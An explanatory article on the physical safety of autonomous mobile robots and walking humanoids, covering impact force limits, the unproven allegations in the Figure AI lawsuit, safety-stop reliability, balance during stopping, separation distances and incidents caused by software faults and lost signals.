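An AMR can lose its load by stopping too hard. A stack of boxes 40 cm deep, with its centre of mass 60 cm above the platform, begins to tip when the vehicle brakes at about a third of the acceleration of gravity. At 1.5 m/s, this happens if the vehicle stops in less than about 35 cm. A sudden stop to avoid hitting a pedestrian could therefore throw boxes onto them, so the designer has to choose a braking distance short enough for the scanner's range but long enough to keep the load stable.

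The goods a robot handles may also be hazardous. It can break a bottle and leave glass on the floor, spill a corrosive cleaner, or puncture a lithium battery and start a fire. If it is holding a knife, the contact area is so small that even a slow movement may cut someone. An assessment of the robot without its load would miss these hazards.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most detailed public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from a lawsuit, and no court has found them to be true. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Gruendel says Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

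The complaint summarised in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* alleges that Figure's F.02 robot moved at "super-human speed" in impact tests and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes another alleged incident, in which a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

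Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. No trial had tested any of them by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure announced in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it had since retired the F.02 in favour of its successor, so the alleged measurements would not directly describe its current robot.

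The alleged force is physically plausible. Twenty times the skull's clamping limit is 2,600 N. In the spring model, a robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg would produce about that much force by hitting a head at 5 m/s, a fast but possible speed for a strong humanoid. The comparison with a fractured skull is harder to judge because it depends on which part of the skull the robot hits, the shape of its hand, and whether "the threshold of pain" meant the skull's limit or that of another body region. Twenty times the chest's brief-contact limit, for example, would be 5,600 N. At work, software may limit the robot's speed and keep it from hitting as hard as it can, so these figures matter most for faults in which the speed limit fails.

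### Do the limits fit humanoids and children?

The part of the formula that describes the human body should work for any machine, since the stiffness of a chest doesn't depend on which robot presses on it. The part that describes the robot is much less certain. An engineer can usually list the few parts of a fixed arm that are likely to touch someone and work out how fast each will move. This is harder for a humanoid because its hands, elbows, knees, feet and head can all move at once.

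The effective mass varies widely too. Applying the rule for arms to a 64 kg Digit carrying a 16 kg load gives an effective mass of 48 kg and a speed limit of 0.38 m/s for contact with the chest. If only a loose forearm with an effective mass of 3 kg touches the person, the limit rises to 1.06 m/s. But if the robot stiffens that arm while walking forwards, much of its body mass may add to the effective mass.

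The formula also applies to only one contact at a time. Two arms closing around somebody could each stay below the force limit and still make it hard to breathe. But the limits would also prevent some useful work. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, which they say is beyond the current collaborative standard. The clamping limits are 210 N for the back and 220 N for the thighs, so a robot with one arm under each could support only about 44 kg. Nurses lift heavier people safely because they spread the load and the patient expects it, and a standard for care robots would need limits that account for both.

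The experiments also tested a limited range of people. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* reports that pain thresholds differ with body build as well as body region, and that earlier research found a significantly lower threshold in obese people. For someone with brittle bones or thin skin, pain may not come early enough to be a reliable warning of injury.

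None of these studies gives limits for children. Putting a child's measurements into the formula raises the permissible speed, because a child is lighter and softer than an adult, and lower mass and lower stiffness both increase the result. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, describe the overall stiffness of a child's head as almost as low as that of some limb muscles. If the chest in the earlier example had half the stiffness and an effective mass of 10 kg, the limit would rise from 0.63 to 1.12 m/s. That speed would be safe only if a child could tolerate the same force as an adult, which is not a safe assumption.

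Children are also shorter, so a movement that would hit an adult in the stomach can hit a child in the face. ISO/TS 15066 allows no extra force for brief contact with the face, and its clamping limit for the face is less than half that for the chest. A speed that is acceptable for contact with an adult's body therefore gives little protection to small children standing within reach of a robot at a show.

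## Why can stopping a legged robot be dangerous?

A walking humanoid may fall when its power is cut, so it has to keep its motors and balance software running while it stops and for as long as it stands still afterwards. Engineers can calculate how often an ordinary safety stop will fail, but they have no established failure rate for the balance software. Stopping can also take more than a second, so people have to keep further away.

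### How an ordinary safety stop works

A light curtain is a row of beams between two posts, which factories often put across an opening in a workcell. When a worker walks through it, the robot arm inside stops in three stages. In the detection stage, the worker's body breaks a beam and the curtain switches off its output signal. In the evaluation stage, a safety controller registers the lost signal and commands a stop. In the reaction stage, two heavy switches called contactors open and cut power to the motors. Springs then close the brakes in the arm's joints.

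The curtain's signal, the contactors and the open brakes all need electricity, so a cut cable or a failed power supply stops the arm, just as a person in the beam does.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for robot arms. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brakes the machine under power and cuts the power once it has stopped. Category 2 also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting a machine down when there is danger, but category 2 is not. Some robot arms do pause under power when a person comes near, but a monitor cuts the power if the arm then moves.

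Even a category 1 stop, which brakes the machine before cutting its power, may not rely on the braking for safety. *Definitions*, from the motor-drive maker Schneider Electric, describes the controlled braking phase as "not safety-relevant". If the braking fails, an arm keeps moving for a moment, but the power still goes off.

Cutting power also works for an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) with spring-closed brakes, as long as the braking does not throw its load. The vehicle stops within a short distance and stays there, even if its battery is flat or its computer has crashed.

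### How rarely a stop may fail

A safety stop can fail unnoticed, for example if a contactor's contacts weld together. The standard ISO 13849-1 therefore assigns safety functions a performance level (PL), from a to e, based on their average probability of dangerous failure per hour. Certifico lists the hourly bands, and the last column below converts them into years for one machine running day and night.

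| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The long times are less reassuring for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots ran nonstop, each with a safety function at the weak end of PL d, about nine of the functions would fail dangerously each year. A failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone finds the fault.

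Designers reach the higher grades partly through redundancy, where two parts do the same job and either one is enough. The arm has two contactors in series for this reason. If each fails dangerously once in a million hours on average and nobody checks them for 20 years, there is roughly a 3% chance that both will have failed, or an average of more than 10⁻⁷ double failures per hour. If the controller checks them every day and refuses to restart the arm after finding a fault, both would have to fail on the same day, so the rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The share of dangerous failures that such checks detect is called the diagnostic coverage.

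Redundancy helps much less when a single cause, such as overheating, disables both parts. If one failure in ten had a shared cause, the two contactors would fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, thousands of times more often than by coincidence. Engineers therefore also have to assess how well the design resists these common-cause failures.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use as their reference an emergency stop published by their employer, the engineering company Siemens. Its detection stage contributes 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its evaluation stage 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ and its reaction stage 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, and is below the whole range for PL e. The exact number depends on the method, as a parallel standard, IEC 62061, gives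 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ for the same equipment, but both methods put the stop in their top grade for machinery.

The reaction stage of this reference stop consists of two contactors that cut the power, and a walking humanoid cannot safely be stopped that way.

### Stopping on two legs

Locking a walking humanoid's joints with brakes would not keep it upright, because a stiff robot on one foot still topples. Its safe state is to stand still while actively balancing, which requires working sensors, motors and software. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap", because ordinary machines fail into a passive state that needs no control.

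A humanoid can still fall after it comes to rest because it needs a running program to stay balanced, whereas brakes hold a stopped robot arm in place. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a hard shove could bring the humanoid down while somebody is standing near it.

Stopping may also require another step. In the pendulum model of a leaning robot, gravity accelerates a body that is ahead of its foot and slows one that is behind it. A robot moving forwards at speed *v* comes to rest directly above its foot if the foot is ahead of its centre of mass by

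*d* = *v* √(*h*/*g*)

where *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* the acceleration of gravity. Researchers call this spot the capture point. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, walking at 1 m/s, it is 30 cm ahead. If the robot's toes reach only 15 cm ahead of its centre of mass, it can stop without another step only below about 0.5 m/s.

Carrying a load makes stopping harder. If a 64 kg robot holds a 16 kg tote 40 cm in front of its body and doesn't lean back, the combined centre of mass shifts 8 cm forwards. That leaves 7 cm of foot ahead of the centre of mass and lowers the maximum speed from which the robot can stop without taking a step to about 0.23 m/s.

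If the command to stop arrives while one leg is swinging, the robot usually cannot freeze. It has to put the foot down in the right place before it can settle into a standing posture. It can stop sooner if both feet are already on the floor. Safety calculations have to use the slower stopping time, because a person may step in at any point in the stride.

Braking too hard can make a legged robot fall. The robot begins to tip over its toes when its deceleration exceeds *g* times the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its toes, divided by the height of its centre of mass. If that distance is 15 cm and the height is 0.9 m, the limit is 1.6 m/s², about half the deceleration at which the stack of boxes on an AMR began to tip. An AMR with a low, well-secured load can brake harder to stop sooner, but a humanoid has to stop as quickly as it can without reaching a state from which its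 balance controller can't recover.

### The Siemens study

Ding and colleagues built a safety stop for a Unitree G1, the small humanoid involved in several of the accidents at shows. The robot picked up a one-inch cube at one station along a conveyor and dropped it at another. Its workspace was about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of the edge, and a light curtain monitored the open side.

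When a person or the robot crosses the curtain, or someone presses the emergency button, a safety controller outside the cell sends a stop command by radio. The safety messages carry sequence numbers and checksums so the receiver can detect missing or corrupted ones. If valid messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out within 192 milliseconds (ms) and the robot halts. Software on the G1's own computer passes the stop command to the walking controller, which brings the robot to a balanced stand. The robot is not allowed to move again until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed a reset.

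The equipment outside the robot is conventional, and its failure rate could be calculated with existing methods, but Ding and colleagues have not yet done so for this cell. The figure of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ is for the reference stop with contactors. They have no failure rate for the robot's own reaction. Its computer is an ordinary commercial one that does not meet a safety standard, and Unitree's walking controller is proprietary, with no established figures for its failures or for how many of them it would detect. They therefore do not claim a performance level for the complete stop.

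The missing number, the probability that a stop makes the robot fall, could easily outweigh all the others. Suppose somebody crosses the curtain once in every 24 hours of operation, and the robot falls in one stop out of 1,000. It would then fall once in 24,000 hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which would be in the band for PL a. The detection and evaluation stages of the reference stop fail about 7,000 times less often, so improving them further would barely reduce the overall failure rate.

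It is unclear which stop category the halt belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but they have not verified whether or when the power goes off. If the motors stay on for as long as the robot stands, the halt fits category 2 better, and under wenglor's rule it could not be used as a response to danger.

The researchers also added up how long each stage takes, using data sheets, configured settings and their own measurements.

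| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module reads the signal | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms normally, up to 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms |

Their worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds if the radio works normally, and the robot's own movement takes 1.0 second of that. If the message takes the full 192 ms, the total rises to about 1.27 seconds.

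They tested loss of the signal in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable stand without falling, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest trial took roughly 0.1 seconds longer than the sum of the watchdog limit and the longest stopping time in the table.

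The results are encouraging for a lost signal, a fault that used to make some humanoids fall. But 12 successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the robot fell in one stop out of five, it would complete 12 in a row without falling about 7% of the time. The trials also don't show what happens if the balance software crashes or a joint sensor fails, because all four methods interrupted the command and left that software undisturbed.

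Ding and colleagues planned to test emergency stops and people crossing the curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, with 20 to 30 trials of each if resources allowed. They report the timing figures but no count of falls for these cases. They left four questions for later work: how stopping distance changes with walking speed, how many lost radio messages the system tolerates, how often it stops unnecessarily, and how reliably it restarts. They tested one robot doing one task in one small area, where it never had to switch between wireless access points as it might in a large warehouse.

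### How far away must people be?

Somebody who crosses a light curtain keeps walking while the robot is still stopping. The curtain therefore has to be far enough from the robot that the person cannot reach it in time. Ding and colleagues use the formula

*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*

where *S* is the separation distance, *K* the person's approach speed, *T* the time the whole system needs to stop, and *C* an allowance for how far a body part can get past the curtain before a beam detects it. For walking, *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second. With *T* = 1.1 s, the first term alone is 1.76 m. Of this, 1.6 m is due to the second in which the robot comes to rest, and only about 0.2 m to everything else. At 1.3 s, the slowest result in the trials, the distance would be 2.08 m.

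These distances are large for a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. If the curtain ran along a long side, every point in the cell would be too close to it. If it ran along a short side, the robot would have 1.24 m of the cell's length to work in, including the reach of its arms. The curtain may stand outside the cell, and Ding and colleagues use the formula to justify such an offset, but then the cell and curtain together take up much more floor than the robot needs for its work.

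The standard behind the formula, ISO 13855, changed in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the current version is

*S* = (*K* · *T*) + *D*_DS + *Z*

The term *D*_DS replaces *C* and, according to Controls, Drives & Automation, now accounts for reaching over, through and under the curtain's beams. *Z* stands for supplements. The study uses an older expression for *C*, which gives 128 mm for a curtain that can detect an object 30 mm wide, so the study's full distance needs recalculating, but the 1.76 m does not change. Pilz gives a higher approach speed of 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm, but allows the walking speed when the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, as it does here.

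A humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain when someone crosses it. If it approaches at 0.5 m/s, continues for 0.12 s until the command arrives and then slows evenly to a stop over one second, it covers another 0.31 m. The new edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), includes a calculation for moving machines, which Ding and colleagues did not use.

The standard still leaves out children under 14 and anyone who is running. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 3.3 m in 1.1 seconds. The standard also excludes risks from "gravity falls", which seem to include a humanoid toppling over. A rigid robot 1.3 m tall can land with its head 1.3 m from its feet, so a safety distance based only on where it can walk and reach may be too short.

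Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping a robot according to its distance from the nearest person. The latest ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control. It suits an AMR well because an AMR brakes predictably. An AMR that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.95 s and 0.86 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 m in that time, so the AMR has to start braking when they are about 2.4 m apart. If it has already slowed to 0.5 m/s, 0.9 m is enough. It can therefore pass people slowly and speed up again in an empty aisle.

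Slowing down should help a humanoid too, since below a certain speed it can stop without taking another step. But sensors that measure the distance to a person cannot guarantee that the robot will execute the stop reliably. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a conference session covered by Tech Briefs (2025) that AMRs stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A humanoid that stopped for every obstacle ahead, as an AMR can, could never pick up a tote.

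### How Digit's stop changed

Agility Robotics has several times changed how its humanoid, Digit, stops, and one improvement created a new hazard. Agility's *Built for the Real World* explains that up to the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication with that controller failed.

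Agility Robotics then moved the safety controller into its robot, Digit, so the controller no longer needed a radio link. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting power, even if communication fails. The company announced these changes in March 2025, along with an emergency button on the robot and another on a wireless hand control.

Agility Robotics says Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions that meet PL d. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the corresponding probability of dangerous failure as 0.00001 to 0.0001 percent per hour. The rating probably covers the stop command and the final power cut, but not whether Digit stays upright between the two, when it is most likely to fall. That interval matters much less for a robot arm, because cutting the power would stop the arm anyway.

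Agility did not consider the new stop sufficient and kept its deployed robots in workcells. Wise said in 2025 that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the workcells limited which jobs Digit could do. They also take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

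Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without such walls, can also stop by sitting down. If it can hold that posture without power, sitting has an advantage over standing because the seated robot doesn't depend on the balance software. But lowering a 129 kg machine under control takes time and working motors. An ISO group is still writing the standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

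If a humanoid can stop safely from some positions but not others, a program could monitor for the unsafe ones and act before the robot reaches them. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that carried an object from a conveyor cart to another place and released it.

They defined a successful stop as one in which the robot, starting from its current position and motion, reaches a stable stand within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it should not hit or exceeding its joint limits. Because pushes and friction vary, the network estimates the probability of a successful stop from moment to moment, and the robot should stop early if the estimate becomes too low.

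Training requires many examples of stops that go wrong, which would wreck a real robot. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the robot at work, copied its positions into a simulator and triggered a stop from each one. Most of the positions were safe to stop in and added little to the training, so in the next round the researchers took more samples from the parts of the task where the network's errors showed it was unreliable. With about 7,300 examples collected this way, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe positions in simulation, compared with 78.3% when it was trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples.

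On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe positions but raised false alarms for 30.0% of safe ones. The correct answers here also came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the network predicts the simulator's results from real positions. The network is not yet connected to the software that would trigger a stop.

The network mostly learned to recognise collisions rather than falls. In most of the unsafe cases, the legs stayed still and the robot's upper body hit something as the arms moved to their resting position. The stopping program had no information about the surroundings, so it could swing an arm into the conveyor, or into a person standing there. These results don't show how well the network would predict falls in mid-stride.

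That weakness showed when Sun and colleagues raised the range of floor friction in the simulator beyond what the network had seen in training. The network's recognition of unsafe positions dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that the feet could no longer slip slightly during hard braking, so the robot tipped over the edges of its feet. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, says a performance level describes a safety function "under foreseeable conditions", and a floor with more grip is foreseeable in a warehouse.

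A more cautious threshold catches more unsafe positions but also raises more false alarms. At the most cautious setting in the simulation tests, the network correctly classified 99.4% of unsafe positions but only 62% of safe ones. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, so a very cautious monitor might keep interrupting the work the robot is there to do.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe positions meets the requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2, a grade on a scale parallel to the performance levels. This does not hold for a monitor that works continuously, because SIL 2 then allows 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, like PL d, whereas 99.4% is a share of the positions in a test. Converting that share to an hourly rate requires knowing how often the robot gets into an unsafe position. If that happened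 once an hour and each case were independent, the monitor would miss about 0.006 cases per hour, some 6,000 times the upper limit. SIL 2 allows a failure probability of up to one in a hundred only when a safety function has to act very rarely, about once a year or less.

Even a much higher score would not account for a crashed computer, a faulty sensor or a floor unlike any in the simulator. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, are more cautious in their own study. They accept that such a monitor could reduce the risk, but say that a network trained on data does not by itself provide a failure rate or diagnostic coverage that an engineer could certify. Until someone can establish those figures for the balancing itself, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it makes a safety stop, and using physical protection against falls.

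## What happens when the software has a bug or loses a signal?

A robot with a software fault often keeps moving, but acts on wrong or outdated information or runs a program meant for another situation. A second computer running the same program gives little protection, because it has the same bug. A separate safety controller can stop many of the resulting movements, but not those that stay within the limits it enforces.

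### Wrong and outdated information

A robot's software continually estimates the robot's position, posture and speed from joint sensors, a motion sensor that measures tilt and rotation, and often cameras or laser scanners. An error in this state estimate can make a humanoid fall even if all its hardware works.

The most candid public record of such faults comes from a 2015 contest for disaster-response robots held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, after which many teams reported what had gone wrong. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe a robot that misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off rough terrain.

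MIT traced a fall by its humanoid robot to a "yaw wrap error". Yaw is the direction the robot faces, which software often stores as a number between −180 and 180 degrees. If a robot facing 179 degrees turns 2 degrees further, its yaw becomes −179, and a program that simply subtracts one number from the other calculates a turn of 358 degrees instead of 2. MIT does not describe what its controller did next, but a robot that tried to undo such a turn could easily lose its balance.

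Correct data can also arrive too late. An AMR travelling at 1.5 m/s has moved 30 cm since a scan taken 0.2 seconds ago. A frozen sensor is harder to notice because it repeats a plausible value. Designers therefore attach a time stamp or counter to each reading so the program can reject old ones. After rejecting a reading, an AMR can brake without knowing exactly where it is, but a humanoid needs fresh tilt readings to stay upright.

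Sometimes the computer has up-to-date sensor data but sends its commands too late. Suppose a balance program has to send a command every 2 milliseconds and usually needs only 1 millisecond to calculate it. If the computer interrupts the program for 60 milliseconds once an hour to write a log file, the motors miss 30 commands in a row. A ten-minute test would probably not reveal the problem.

A robot also needs a planned response to a lost radio link. At the DARPA contest, one team lost contact with its humanoid for at least six minutes while it stood in front of stairs. As Atkeson and colleagues understand it, another team's robot lost its link while driving a car, which then crashed. They point out that the robot could easily have stopped the car by itself.

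A humanoid robot dancing at a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026 unexpectedly hugged a student, who was not hurt. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, attributes the hug to interference from drone signals. Interference alone does not fully explain it, because message checks like those in the Siemens study let a robot detect interference and halt. The robot must also have handled the lost signal badly, perhaps by continuing its dance in the wrong place.

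### The robots that thrashed in mid-air

Two videos from 2025 show a Unitree H1, a 1.8 m, 47 kg humanoid, thrashing while it hung from a support. In the first, which spread in May, the robot was on a test frame in a Chinese factory. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that two engineers dodged the robot's arms, that one engineer switched it off, and that a coding error was "probably" to blame. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's theory that the tether at the robot's head made it sense a fall. Unitree had not confirmed any explanation to New Atlas, so the cause remains unknown.

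The second case, in July, has a better explanation. An H1 owned by the robot-fighting company REK thrashed until the crane holding it crashed, narrowly missing technicians. REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, writing in a post that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv was in a position to know which program was running, but that post is the only source for the explanation.

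It is physically plausible, though. When a standing robot tips forwards, its controller can swing a leg and plant the foot ahead of the body, and the floor helps stop the fall. If the robot is hanging, the foot never lands. Swinging the leg forwards also tips the torso further forwards, just as someone on a swivel chair turns left when they swing their arms to the right. The motion sensor measures the extra tilt as a worse fall, so the controller commands a bigger swing.

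As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each step on the floor halves the robot's lean, so a lean of 5 degrees shrinks to about 0.6 degrees in three steps. If each swing in mid-air instead makes the lean a fifth larger, the same 5-degree lean exceeds 30 degrees after ten swings. Some controllers also add up past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. This helps a standing robot compensate for a heavy load, but in mid-air the total can keep growing until the motors reach their limit.

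The H1's maximum joint torque is 360 newton-metres, according to New Atlas. At the end of a limb 0.8 m long, that would produce 450 N, more than three times the clamping limit for the chest.

A simple precaution is to check that the feet are carrying weight before the balance program starts, and to relax the joints if the weight disappears. The check has to allow for running, when both feet briefly leave the floor. It also needs more than one sensor, because with only one, a fault could make a standing robot go limp.

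### Wrong modes, restarts and updates

In another fall at the DARPA contest, MIT's humanoid landed face first on the asphalt while getting out of a car. The program that used the robot's foot to work the throttle was still running. A team member says in Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to Do Easy Stuff Is Still Hard* that the robot was running about a hundred processes and the team forgot to turn that one off. The software could have prevented the fall by keeping the robot in the car until the driving program had ended.

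The fall broke the robot's right arm and one of its joint sensors. The team noticed the bad readings and switched to a different sensor mode, according to Engadget (2015). The robot then did most of the remaining tasks with its left hand.

Even a correct change of mode can jolt a robot. Atkeson and colleagues found that their controller's commands jumped whenever a foot touched or left the ground, because the program suddenly had to solve different equations. They fixed this by phasing in the change over a short period.

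Restarting is risky because people may have approached the robot while it was stopped. If the program restarts after a crash while a worker is reaching in to clear a jam, the robot could carry out a command left over from before the crash. An autonomous mobile robot that someone has pushed two metres aside may still calculate its route from its old position. After a restart, a robot should discard old commands, work out where it is and wait for a person to confirm that it may move.

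A faulty update can put the same error into a whole fleet overnight. Even without new software, a small change can make settings that worked before stop working. At the contest, Atkeson's team had to adjust several settings that had been stable through long testing, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

### The crashes in Beijing

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the fastest robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Robots in the final then ran straight into a padded wall behind the finish line, and some had to be carried off.

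The rules of the 100-metre race allowed the humanoid robots to crash into the wall beyond the finish line, although the crashes looked like a software failure. According to 人民網日本語版's *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), the robots began to brake only once their sensors had detected the finish line, and braking hard would have toppled them. A developer at the centre that built the winning robot told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that the wall was too close to the line for the robots to slow down in time, but that in training they can slow down and stay standing.

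The arithmetic supports this account. The winner averaged 11.6 m/s. A running robot can brake harder than a standing one by landing each foot well ahead of its body, but even braking at 4 m/s², the winner would need about 17 m to stop from that speed. A 0.3-second delay in recognising the line would add another 3.5 m.

In a 400-metre heat, another robot stood at the start while its two rivals ran a full lap. The Chinese news outlet 极目新闻 reports that the robot apparently did not register the starting gun. Missing that signal was harmless because the robot stayed still without it, but the sprinters needed a signal to stop, so any delay kept them running.

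The causes of the other crashes are less clear. In a practice run, a robot hit a padded wall, fell and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, 2026). During the weightlifting, a robot lost its balance and fell onto the judges' table (Open Magazine, *It came for the gold, found the judges instead*, 2026). Neither report identifies a software fault. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre behind the winning sprinter, told Yicai Global that poor control can throw a fast robot off balance in a bend (*Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026), but this general difficulty does not explain any particular crash.

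### Vehicles that stop too late or meet each other

An AMR's protective field, the area in which a person triggers a stop, has to be longer than the stopping distance. The AMR in the earlier braking example stops from 1.5 m/s within 0.86 m, so a field of 1 m is just long enough. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, the AMR needs 1.43 m to stop. It would hit a person standing at the edge of the field at about 0.9 m/s, over six times the contact speed calculated earlier for a 300 kg vehicle and a shin.

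Many AMRs switch to a shorter scanner field at low speed to pass through narrow gaps. If the software selects a 30 cm field while the vehicle is travelling at 1.5 m/s, the vehicle covers the 30 cm in its reaction time of 0.2 seconds, before it starts braking. This can happen even when the scanner, safety controller and brakes are all working correctly. To prevent it, the safety controller should choose the field using its own measurement of speed, not one supplied by the main software.

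A scanner that sweeps a single flat plane 20 cm above the floor detects a standing person's legs. It can miss the outstretched arm of someone lying on the floor, a worker leaning out of a rack above that plane, or the raised forks of a forklift, which might hit the AMR's load and knock it onto someone. More sensors can cover these gaps, but an ordinary camera that sends data only to the route planner gives the safety controller no information.

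Fleet software adds the risk that vehicles will run into each other. It typically reserves each piece of floor for one vehicle at a time. If a vehicle loses its radio link and stops, but the software assumes it has moved on, the software may give the same space to another vehicle.

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that nobody was injured and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. About 800 staff left the building, and around 100 firefighters attended. They needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021).

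Ocado did not say in its statement why the robots collided. A fleet software error, a failed brake or a slipping wheel could have caused it. Keeping people off the grid protected them from the impact, but the fire forced everyone in the building to leave.

### Why a second copy does not help

Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic errors. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. A systematic error is a mistake in the design, the program or its settings, and it has the same effect whenever the same conditions occur. At the DARPA contest, a program design error and a hardware failure in an arm spoiled two attempts by one humanoid at a cutting task, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

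Redundancy, like the two contactors that cut a robot arm's power, protects well against random failures. A second computer also helps if the first one breaks. But two computers running MIT's program would both miscalculate the same turn, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

A second program written by a different team offers more protection, because the two teams may make different mistakes. They could still work from the same wrong requirement, such as a stopping distance measured with an empty AMR.

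Testing finds many systematic errors but can miss rare ones. Three leading teams at the DARPA contest had bugs that caused falls or poor performance despite extensive tests in simulation and on replicas of the course. Suppose a bug appears on average once in 10,000 operating hours. A 500-hour test would have about a 95% chance of missing it, but a fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would encounter it about twice a day.

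Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) would have helped much, because these methods rely on assumptions about friction, delays and wear that don't hold in the real world. This is a good argument about slipping feet but a weak one about the yaw error, which is an arithmetic mistake. A program could check every pair of headings, to the nearest degree, in well under a second.

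### What an independent safety controller catches

Agility Robotics says that Digit's onboard safety controller can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It can do so only if the mistake affects something the safety controller measures.

| Fault | What the safety controller can detect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The main computer freezes | Its regular signal stops arriving | The robot stops |
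| An AMR's route planner uses an old scan | A person in the protective field | The AMR stops |
| A balance program runs while the robot hangs | Joints moving too fast | The robot stops if the speed limit is low enough |
| The protective field is too short for the load | A person, but too late | The AMR hits the person while braking |
| Fleet software parks an AMR across a fire exit | Nothing unusual | The exit stays blocked |

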